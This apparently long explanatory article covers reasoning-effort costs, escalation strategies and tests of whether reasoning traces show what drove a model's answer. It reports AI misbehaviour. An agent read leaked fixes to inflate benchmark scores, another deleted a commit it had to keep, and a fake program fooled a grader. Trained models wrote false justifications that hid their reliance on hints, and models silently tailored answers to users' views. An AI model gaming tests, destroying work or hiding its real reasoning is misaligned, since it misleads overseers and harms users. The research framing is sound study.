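In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 employees of a large technology company using agents to make videos or small web applications. In sessions without the assistant being tested, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs.

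Both the 35% and the 65% include some productive time and some wasted time. One participant used the time away to answer a manager's questions, while another shopped for a gift. Of those who stayed, some reviewed the agent's code and some sat idle. In separate interviews with 12 daily users, one said they had spent longer on Twitter during a wait than they intended. Participants in the sessions were sharing their screens with a researcher, so they may have stayed on the task more than they would at work.

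*Sidekick* (2026) found similar differences between people. Some left AI tools running in the background, while others kept checking on them to avoid losing their flow. After a long wait, users often had to scroll through logs to work out what had happened. Very short waits seem harder to use. Only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment described doing something useful with it, though the survey didn't ask about that directly.

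A simple correction is to multiply the waiting cost by the share of the wait that the user loses. If that share is 65%, waiting in the running example costs $0.48 and is still 83% of the total. The API charge exceeds the waiting cost only if users lose less than about 13% of the wait. For the $4.62 coding task, the threshold is 37%, and a developer who runs several agents at once could plausibly lose less than that. For a job that runs overnight, the share is close to zero, so the API bill is the better measure.

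### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to limit the wait is to make the model answer after a fixed number of reasoning tokens, as Qwen3's budget control does. At 80 tokens a second, a budget of 1,500 tokens reduces the reasoning time in the example from 75 seconds to 19. But the model may not have reached a conclusion by then.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They tried two ways of getting an answer from an unfinished trace. The first forced the reasoning model to answer at once. The second passed the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace to Jev, a separate model that picks an option without writing any text. If the reasoning model finished within the budget, they used its own answer.

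| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76.9% | 88.3% |
| Cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev answers | 75.8% | about 82% |
| Cut at 1,500 tokens, same model answers | 71.7% | 72.9% |

The estimated average time fell from 72.6 seconds to 16.5 with Jev answering. The average loss of accuracy was small, but it varied widely between subjects. On one set of medical examination questions, accuracy was 95.1% with full reasoning and 95.0% with the cut and Jev, partly because most traces there were already shorter than 1,500 tokens. On the science questions, most traces were longer, and the cut lowered accuracy by 6 points with Jev and 15 without it. Forced answering came within a point of full reasoning's average accuracy only when the budget reached 8,000 tokens.

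Some of Jev's advantage comes from its own knowledge rather than from reading traces. Given only the questions, it scored 68.0%, compared with 53.4% for the reasoning models when they had to answer without a trace. Adding Jev to a product therefore also adds a second model's knowledge.

Both times are estimates, because the researchers didn't stop any model while it was running. They saved complete traces, worked out where the cut would have fallen, and calculated the wait from each model's writing speed and the time needed for the answering call. The calculation doesn't separately account for the delay before the first token or for cancelling a request. The researchers chose to highlight 1,500 tokens after seeing the results.

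The method needs the raw trace as the model writes it, so it doesn't work with products that return only a summary. A simpler option is to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna alone at low effort, which cost less than the combination of a truncated trace and Jev in all 28 comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18. A developer should therefore time a fast model at low effort before building a system to interrupt a slow one.

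## Choosing how much reasoning to use for a task

A successful run shows that the model solved the task, but not whether a lower effort setting would have solved it. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, how much work was necessary. Users can find out by running the same tasks at several effort settings and comparing the results.

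### Running the comparison

A comparison of effort settings starts with a random sample of real tasks whose results someone can mark as right or wrong. The model version, prompt, tools and agent software stay fixed, and only the effort setting changes. Each task should run several times at every available setting, including "none" if the model has it, with the result, cost and time recorded for each run. The limits on output, time and spending have to be high enough for the highest setting. Otherwise, a failure at that setting may only mean that the model hit a limit.

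Repeated runs matter because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either of two effort settings. If it tries the task once at each, there is a 25% chance that it succeeds at the lower setting and fails at the higher one. A few such reversals are therefore expected even when effort makes no difference.

Comparing reasoning settings task by task is the most informative method. With one result per task at each setting, the relevant counts are tasks gained (solved only at the higher setting) and tasks lost (solved only at the lower one). As a rough test, the difference is probably more than luck if the gap between the two counts exceeds twice the square root of their sum. With 15 tasks gained and 5 lost, the gap is 10 and the threshold is about 9, so the result passes. If a fifth of all tasks change result, the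 smallest difference the test can detect is about 9 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 4.5 with 400. With several runs per task, the same idea applies to the change in each task's success rate.

The last step is to work out the cost of each additional success, as in the earlier comparison of Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

### What higher effort gained and lost

Sun and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of their four benchmarks need only a single answer. The models attempted each of the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) ten times, and each of the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond four times. The other two test agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) and 44 repairs to real software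 projects (SWE-Bench Pro). The budget allowed one run of each agent task at each setting.

On the single-answer benchmarks, accuracy mostly rose with effort, and much of the gain came from the first increases in effort. GPT-5.6 Luna got 25.3% of its AIME attempts right with reasoning off, 75.7% at "low" and 96.7% at "xhigh". Claude Sonnet 5, however, fell from 79.7% with reasoning off to 72.3% at "low", possibly because it wrote more of its working in the visible answer when reasoning was off.

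A model can fail tasks at a higher reasoning setting that it solved at a lower one, and average accuracy doesn't show these losses. When Inkling moved from "low" to "medium" on the science questions, it gained 21 questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16, counting a question as solved if any of the four attempts was right. On Terminal-Bench, every model lost at least one task between its lowest and highest settings. GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it moved from "high" to "xhigh", so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

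That fall could easily be due to chance, since the gap is three and the threshold in the rough test above is about seven. To check whether losses persist across repeated runs, Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per setting. Even when a task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed, each of the five models lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven and lost 12 between "high" and "xhigh".

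Four runs don't eliminate luck either. A task that a model solves 30% of the time at both settings still has an 18% chance of counting as lost under this stricter rule. Sun and colleagues found that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort made the model worse at those tasks. The result still matters to anyone who will run a task only once, because paying for the top setting doesn't guarantee success on a task that a low-effort run would have solved.

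When a higher reasoning setting does worse, the cause is sometimes visible. On a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at the lower setting. At "max" it checked its work more often, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that had to stay.

Higher effort can also inflate a score. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the official fix for some tasks in the project's history, where an agent can look it up. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at "low" effort and 75.0% at "xhigh", and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% at both settings. A company that builds its test from old support tickets or closed bugs needs to keep the agent from finding the original solutions, or the test will partly measure how well it searches for them.

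### Paying more for the same result

To measure wasted effort, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, going from "low" to "xhigh" multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

For an agent, the number of steps can affect cost more than the length of the reasoning trace. On the standard version of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and longer reasoning explains only part of the increase. The agent also made more calls to the model, 28.4 on average instead of 14.7, and the input charge rose from $0.17 to $0.60 because each call included the growing history. In the DeepSWE runs, input made up 69 to 91% of the API cost and reasoning at most 15%.

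The number of steps also explains why switching reasoning off can be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at "low". Switching reasoning off saved the cost of the reasoning but raised the input cost from about 0.2 cents to 2.6 cents per task, so the total was 4.6 times as high as at "low". An agent that doesn't plan before acting may need more attempts to solve the same task.

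### Escalation on failure

Low effort solves many tasks with little compute, and high effort solves some others, so it makes sense to try low effort first. A method called escalation on failure runs each task at the model's lowest reasoning setting, checks the result, and reruns only the failures at the highest setting.

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the low-effort run solves, *L* the average cost of a low-effort run and *H* the average cost of a high-effort run. Every task incurs the low cost, and the failures also incur the high cost, so the average cost of escalation is

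*L + (1 − p) · H*

Using high effort for everything costs *H*. Escalation is cheaper when L + (1 − p) · H < H, which simplifies to

*p > L / H*

Running a task at low effort first and rerunning it at high effort if it fails saves money only when the low-effort success rate exceeds the ratio of low cost to high cost. If a low-effort run costs $0.10 and a high-effort run costs $0.40, the threshold is 25%. At a success rate of 60%, this approach costs an average of $0.26 per task, compared with $0.40 for using high effort from the start. At 20%, it costs $0.42.

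This calculation assumes that high effort costs the same on easy tasks as on hard ones. Tasks that low effort solves are usually also cheaper than average to run at high effort, so skipping the second run on them saves less than *H*. The exact condition replaces *H* with the average high-effort cost of those tasks. If that is $0.25 in the example, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. The test runs provide all the numbers needed to calculate the exact threshold.

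Sun and colleagues estimated the savings by combining their recorded runs. Escalation reduced the median model's API cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with always using the highest setting tested. These figures include the cost of both attempts. The results on Terminal-Bench varied much more. The last column includes the value of the user's waiting time, calculated with the full-cost formula.

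| Model | Solved at lowest reasoning setting | Change in API cost | Change in full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9% | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | +88.3% | +54.2% |

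Escalation saves money only if the first attempt is cheap as well as reasonably successful. GLM-5.2 solved 72% of the tasks on the first attempt, but escalation still raised the total cost because its lowest reasoning setting, "high", evidently isn't much cheaper than "max" on these tasks. Escalation raised the cost of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 88%, which is possible only if a low-effort run cost at least 88% as much as a "max" run.

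### The check and the second attempt

Escalation depends on knowing when the first attempt has failed. Sun and colleagues assumed a reliable check from outside the model, such as a benchmark's own tests. Some businesses have similar checks, such as a test suite that code must pass or a purchase order that an invoice must match. Many tasks, such as summarising a meeting or advising a customer, have no such check.

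Even a program that checks results automatically can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents repaired old scientific software or rebuilt engineering tools. The researchers logged 28 defects in their own grading programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

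A check that rejects correct work causes unnecessary escalation, which adds expensive second attempts. If it rejects a quarter of correct results, a low-effort success rate of 60% saves only as much as a rate of 45% would with no false rejections. Accepting wrong work is worse, because the task never gets a second attempt. If low effort fails on 40% of tasks and the check misses one failure in five, 8% of all tasks end with a wrong result that the check accepted.

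Liu and colleagues suggest three ways to test a check. Someone should solve the test cases by the method the instructions prescribe and confirm that the results pass. This exposed four tolerances in their own benchmark that the prescribed methods couldn't meet. If several independent solutions agree but differ from the reference answer, the reference answer should be rechecked. The check should also recalculate any figure the agent reports about its own work. In a fluid dynamics task, a 134-line program that simulated nothing could earn full marks, partly because it reported an error measure of zero and the grader accepted that figure.

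The comparison with high effort is also uneven because escalation allows two attempts at a task instead of one. Sun and colleagues report that escalation matched or improved on the success rate of the highest setting for every model and benchmark. This was guaranteed, because they counted a task as solved if either recorded run solved it. Kimi K3's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 73.0% at "max" to 84.3% with escalation, but any second attempt would probably have produced some of that gain.

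A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt after a failure. Sun and colleagues made this comparison for five models using the DeepSWE runs. Results for three of the models appear below, with costs averaged per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
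| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |

When the number of attempts is equal, escalation no longer has the highest success rate, but it still costs much less than two high-effort attempts. Using high effort both times costs about $73 for each additional task solved with Sol. With Luna it costs about $0.87, so most buyers with these tasks would skip the low-effort attempt. A second attempt also has to start from a clean state, which means someone has to undo any file changes from the first attempt, and this isn't possible for actions such as sending emails.

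Where no check exists, a fixed setting for each type of task, based on a test like the one described above, is for now more dependable than letting the model choose its own effort. Sun and colleagues showed models the task description and asked them for the lowest setting likely to succeed. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over settings assigned at random.

### Which kinds of task repay reasoning

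Testing every task type at every setting is expensive, so a rule about where reasoning helps would save work. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, looked for one in 151 results from seven benchmarks. They scored each comparison with a measure they call the Token Economy Score:

*score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)*

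Accuracy is measured in percentage points, and the token count includes both the reasoning and the answer. A model whose accuracy rises five points while it writes five times as many tokens scores 1. Wani and colleagues call reasoning highly efficient when the score is above 1, marginal between 0 and 1, and wasteful or harmful at 0 or below.

The average score was highest on the 2025 AIME problems and also exceeded 1 on programming problems and on following detailed instructions. It was low on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning helps when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof or a program, but a model that doesn't know a fact can't recover it by thinking longer.

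Part of this pattern could come from differences in how much room was left for improvement. A model that already gets 85% of questions right can gain at most 15 points. Measuring the share of errors eliminated roughly corrects for this. In Sun and colleagues' results, moving from no reasoning to "xhigh" eliminated 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna's errors on AIME and 72% on GPQA. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 99% and 61%. The multi-step mathematics still benefited more, though both models also improved substantially on science questions that Wani and colleagues class as recall.

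The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, as Wani and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a convention that users can adjust. At that threshold, a gain of one percentage point is worth one multiple of the original token count, whatever the tokens cost. Suppose reasoning adds ten points and multiplies the cost of a call by 20, for a score of about 0.5. If the call originally cost $0.0005, each additional correct answer costs about ten cents. If it originally cost $0.05, each one costs $9.50. The score is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to decide whether to switch reasoning on, though it is useful for ranking tasks on one model.

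The results for single steps up in effort are easier to apply. Moving from "medium" to "xhigh" raised GPT-5.2's AIME score by 2.3 points, for about 2.25 times as many tokens, but lowered its score on the programming problems by 0.5 points. Moving from "high" to "max" raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a very hard general examination by 2.4 points but lowered its GPQA score by 1.7, or about three questions. The losses are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the gains are also small, and the higher settings cost much more. Wani and colleagues recommend starting at "medium" or "high" and going further only if a test on representative tasks justifies it.

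They also calculated that reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the total cost in the median reasoning run. That figure applies to single questions with short answers, and it is far above the 15% maximum in the DeepSWE agent runs.

All three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and they argue that running models on one's own hardware can make reasoning affordable. They estimate that a cloud service costs 2 to 26 times as much as an eight-GPU system, which costs about $1 million over five years. The estimate assumes that the system stays busy, and Wani and colleagues warn about low use. If the system does useful work only a tenth of the time, each token costs ten times as much, which would cut the largest advantage from 26 times to 2.6 and make the cheaper cloud models less expensive than the system. Lenovo's commercial interest matters less for the Token Economy Score, which doesn't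 depend on prices.

### The same setting on different models

A rule based on task type doesn't account for differences between models. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested agents on 210 data-analysis tasks at a simulated food delivery company, such as forecasting pay and banning fraudulent accounts. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
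|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every step, while Gemini, Qwen and Muse showed no detectable improvement above "medium". Opus gained most between "low" and "medium", but Sonnet gained only 5.9 points from that step and another 26.4 over the next two. Someone who extrapolated from Sonnet's results at "low" and "medium" would have chosen too low a setting.

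Each model attempted each task once per setting, so the averages over 210 tasks are much more reliable than any individual result. For example, on one fraud task, GPT-6 Astra froze payments to ten groups of dishonest restaurants at "low" and "high" without freezing payments to any innocent ones, but it failed to do so at "medium" and "extra-high". The flattening for Qwen may have occurred because longer reasoning fills the context window sooner. Qwen was the only model to fill its window, which it did in 65 runs.

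Argo-Bench also shows why a cost comparison should include tool charges. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.06 per task in API charges and another $0.65 in database queries. If a higher effort setting changes how often an agent searches a paid database, most of the difference in cost won't appear on the API bill.

More reasoning helped far less in a test of visual perception. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 questions that require looking back and forth across an image, such as tracing a tangled rope or counting regions in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 answered two questions correctly with reasoning off and nine at the "xhigh" setting, which cost nearly 100 times as much per question. It also answered two correctly without seeing the images.

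Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were failing to extract the right details from the image, which more reasoning couldn't fix. Letting GPT-5.5 write and run image-processing code raised its score to 37.6%, at an average cost of $2.74 per question. The models date from mid-2026 and newer ones may do better, but the comparison suggests that when a model fails at every effort setting, a different tool or better input is more likely to help than more reasoning.

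In one case, higher effort went with much lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a simulated physics apparatus and asked which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six steps. On 200 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 15.5% at "low" effort to 8.0% at "high", while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 59.5% to 74.0%. Sol's results varied by apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on an apparatus that shows stress in transparent material. Each of these two had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

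The test design may explain part of Gemini's decline. Lin and colleagues kept the initial output limit the same at every effort setting, at 6,144 tokens for Gemini and 8,192 for Sol. If a response ended without a usable answer, the model got one more request at low effort, with up to 2,048 tokens. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to reach the initial limit and need this shorter retry. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' software tests, a working repair counts as a failure if the run costs more than $5. When accuracy falls at a higher setting, counting the runs that reached a limit and rerunning those tasks with a higher one would help show whether the limit or the reasoning is responsible.

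## Testing whether the trace shows what drove the answer

A reasoning trace reads like an explanation of the answer, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a reasoning trace in the research literature.)

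Whether they are right depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states what influenced the answer. Training like DeepSeek's doesn't reward faithfulness, so it can't be assumed. Researchers also have no routine way to find the true cause of an answer by looking inside the model, so they usually test faithfulness by introducing a known cause and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint test

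A basic version has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question in a new conversation, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favors C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint as a reason for the answer.

Suppose the model answers 200 questions and switches to the hinted option on 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. With only 40 switches, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 40%.

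Some of the 40 answers might have switched without the hint, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a test whose hints point to the correct answer, all 16 would have looked like switches caused by the hint, and their traces would have looked unfaithful for not mentioning it.

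The correction is to run the questions again without the hint and count the same switches. If 8 of the 200 answers move to the option in question anyway, the hint caused only about 32 of the 40 switches, or 80%. The corrected rate is 25% divided by 80%, or 31%. In general,

*corrected rate = share of switches with a mention / [(a − b) / a]*

where *a* is the switching rate with the hint (here 20%) and *b* is the rate without it (4%). Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a correction of this form, calculated separately for each question and capped at 100%. It is generous to the model, since it assumes that every mention occurred in a case where the hint made the difference. It also can't identify which eight traces to ignore.

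The correction matters less with better questions. If the hint points to a randomly chosen wrong option, a model that fixes its own mistake won't be counted as switching to the hinted answer. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

### Changing the trace instead of the question

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Reasoning models did not exist yet, so they tested models prompted to write out their steps. In one version, the correct answers to the worked examples in the prompt were always in the same position. Such cues influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention them. As the blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, this design compares similar cases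 but doesn't alter the reasoning itself.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a 175-billion-parameter chat model's traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and checked whether the answer changed. They cut some traces short, inserted mistakes into others, reworded others, and replaced others entirely with dots.

In one question, the model had to work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then replaced the sentence containing the 24% figure with one that used 20%. Continuing from the altered trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on what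 was in the trace.

The model's final answer with the trace differed from its answer without it more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no trace, and rewording the trace left accuracy about the same. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the trace, not from the extra computation or the exact wording.

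Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on the trace for most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this trend came from a single family of models.

A trace can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model might follow its written steps to the professor's answer without naming the professor. Altering the trace would show that the answer depended on it, but the hint test would count the missing mention of the professor as an omission. For this reason, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers report several kinds of test.

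Both methods need the raw trace. A summary may leave out a mention of the hint that was in the original, so a hint test on summarised traces partly measures what the summariser omits. To alter a trace, researchers also need a model that they can make continue from the edited reasoning, usually one with downloadable weights.

### The 2025 results

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude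 and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

The rates were lower on harder questions. The traces that left out the hint were also substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would include more of its reasoning there. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

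These quizzes were artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed a trace to answer them. But Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned the cues significantly more often than models without a reasoning mode, so these failures don't imply that reasoning models are worse than earlier models.

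### Repetitions in 2026

Newer tests have produced higher figures, partly because the tests changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces mentioned them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

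DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge counted a broader range of statements as mentioning the hint. None of these would mean that the model's reasoning had become more faithful.

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each trace depended on the hint. His second check accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows both results for the same traces.

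| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by one method and the second-lowest by the other. A trace can easily contain the word "professor" without treating the professor's opinion as a reason. Anyone running a hint test should therefore write down what counts as a mention before looking at the results, and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

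Most influences on a deployed model are less obvious than a professor's opinion placed next to the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where a model could tailor its answer to the user's views. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Evidence of the user's views appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

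Gema and colleagues required the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than a mention. All 15 models met this standard less often when the evidence came from a tool result rather than a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the preference at all, so the study also calculated

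*silent influence = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those with no recorded decision*

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those have no recorded decision, the silent share is 20%. The silent share was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model. These figures cover only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, so they include fewer answers that would have been the same anyway.

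More reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce silent influence. Moving from medium to high effort cut the silent share by 5 to 12 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable change between "high" and "max". Instructing models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in silent influence between user messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent influence from user messages rose.

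There is less public evidence for the leading closed models, and most of it comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still detects unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, though less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to use for monitoring than earlier models' traces, and less faithful in some scenarios. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the monitoring findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to avoid detection, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

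The developers' methods differ too much for a ranking. The 25% and 39% figures from 2025 come from tests of two old models on one kind of quiz, so they can't be assumed to apply to current products.

### Hints that need no reasoning

One objection to the hint test is that a model can use an easy hint without writing anything down. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that the model can process such a hint in a single pass, the computation that produces one token. There would then be no reasoning about the hint for the trace to leave out.

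METR gave models hints on their own, with no room to reason, and measured how much probability they put on the answer each hint pointed to. For the three types of hint copied from Anthropic's original tests, every model METR tested put at least 99% on that answer. These hints therefore required no written reasoning.

This explains why a trace can omit the hint, but not what the trace contains instead. In Anthropic's tests, traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, and some argued at length for a wrong answer. A user who reads such an argument gets the wrong idea of why the model chose that answer. Influences that take no working out are also common in practice, such as a customer's stated opinion or a name on a job application.

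### Omissions and falsehoods

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't name the hint may be incomplete and still accurately describe part of the real process. A model's computation is spread over a great many numbers at once, so any description of it in sentences has to leave things out. They tested their argument in three ways, mainly on small models not trained as reasoning models.

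Researchers took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced it even though it didn't mention the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for one of the larger models tested.

They also measured whether the trace carried the hint's influence to the answer. They took the question without the hint and compared two traces, one written without the hint and one written with it:

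*influence through the trace = P(hinted answer | plain question, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | plain question, plain trace)*

For the professor hint, this measure was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the hinted traces didn't mention the professor. The traces apparently contained arguments for the professor's answer, which then affected the final choice. For metadata hints, more of the influence bypassed the trace.

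The third test sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more samples as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only one run in ten would do so at least once in 16 runs about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a user normally sees one trace. Extra samples made little difference for metadata and visual hints in the small models, which suggests that those models hardly ever mention such hints.

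Their automated judge was also poor at recognising when a trace mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

The objection refutes the claim that these traces are mere decoration, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know why the model recommended rejecting a loan. If the applicant's postcode changed the recommendation and the trace mentions only income, the trace leaves out what that person needed to know, even if everything it says about income is true.

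### Tasks too hard to do without a trace

METR makes a stronger case for traces. It argues that a trace is best understood as a scratchpad rather than an account of why the model gave its answer, and that it should reveal the most when the model can't do the task without it. To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer outright while others required doing a calculation or solving a riddle. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B.

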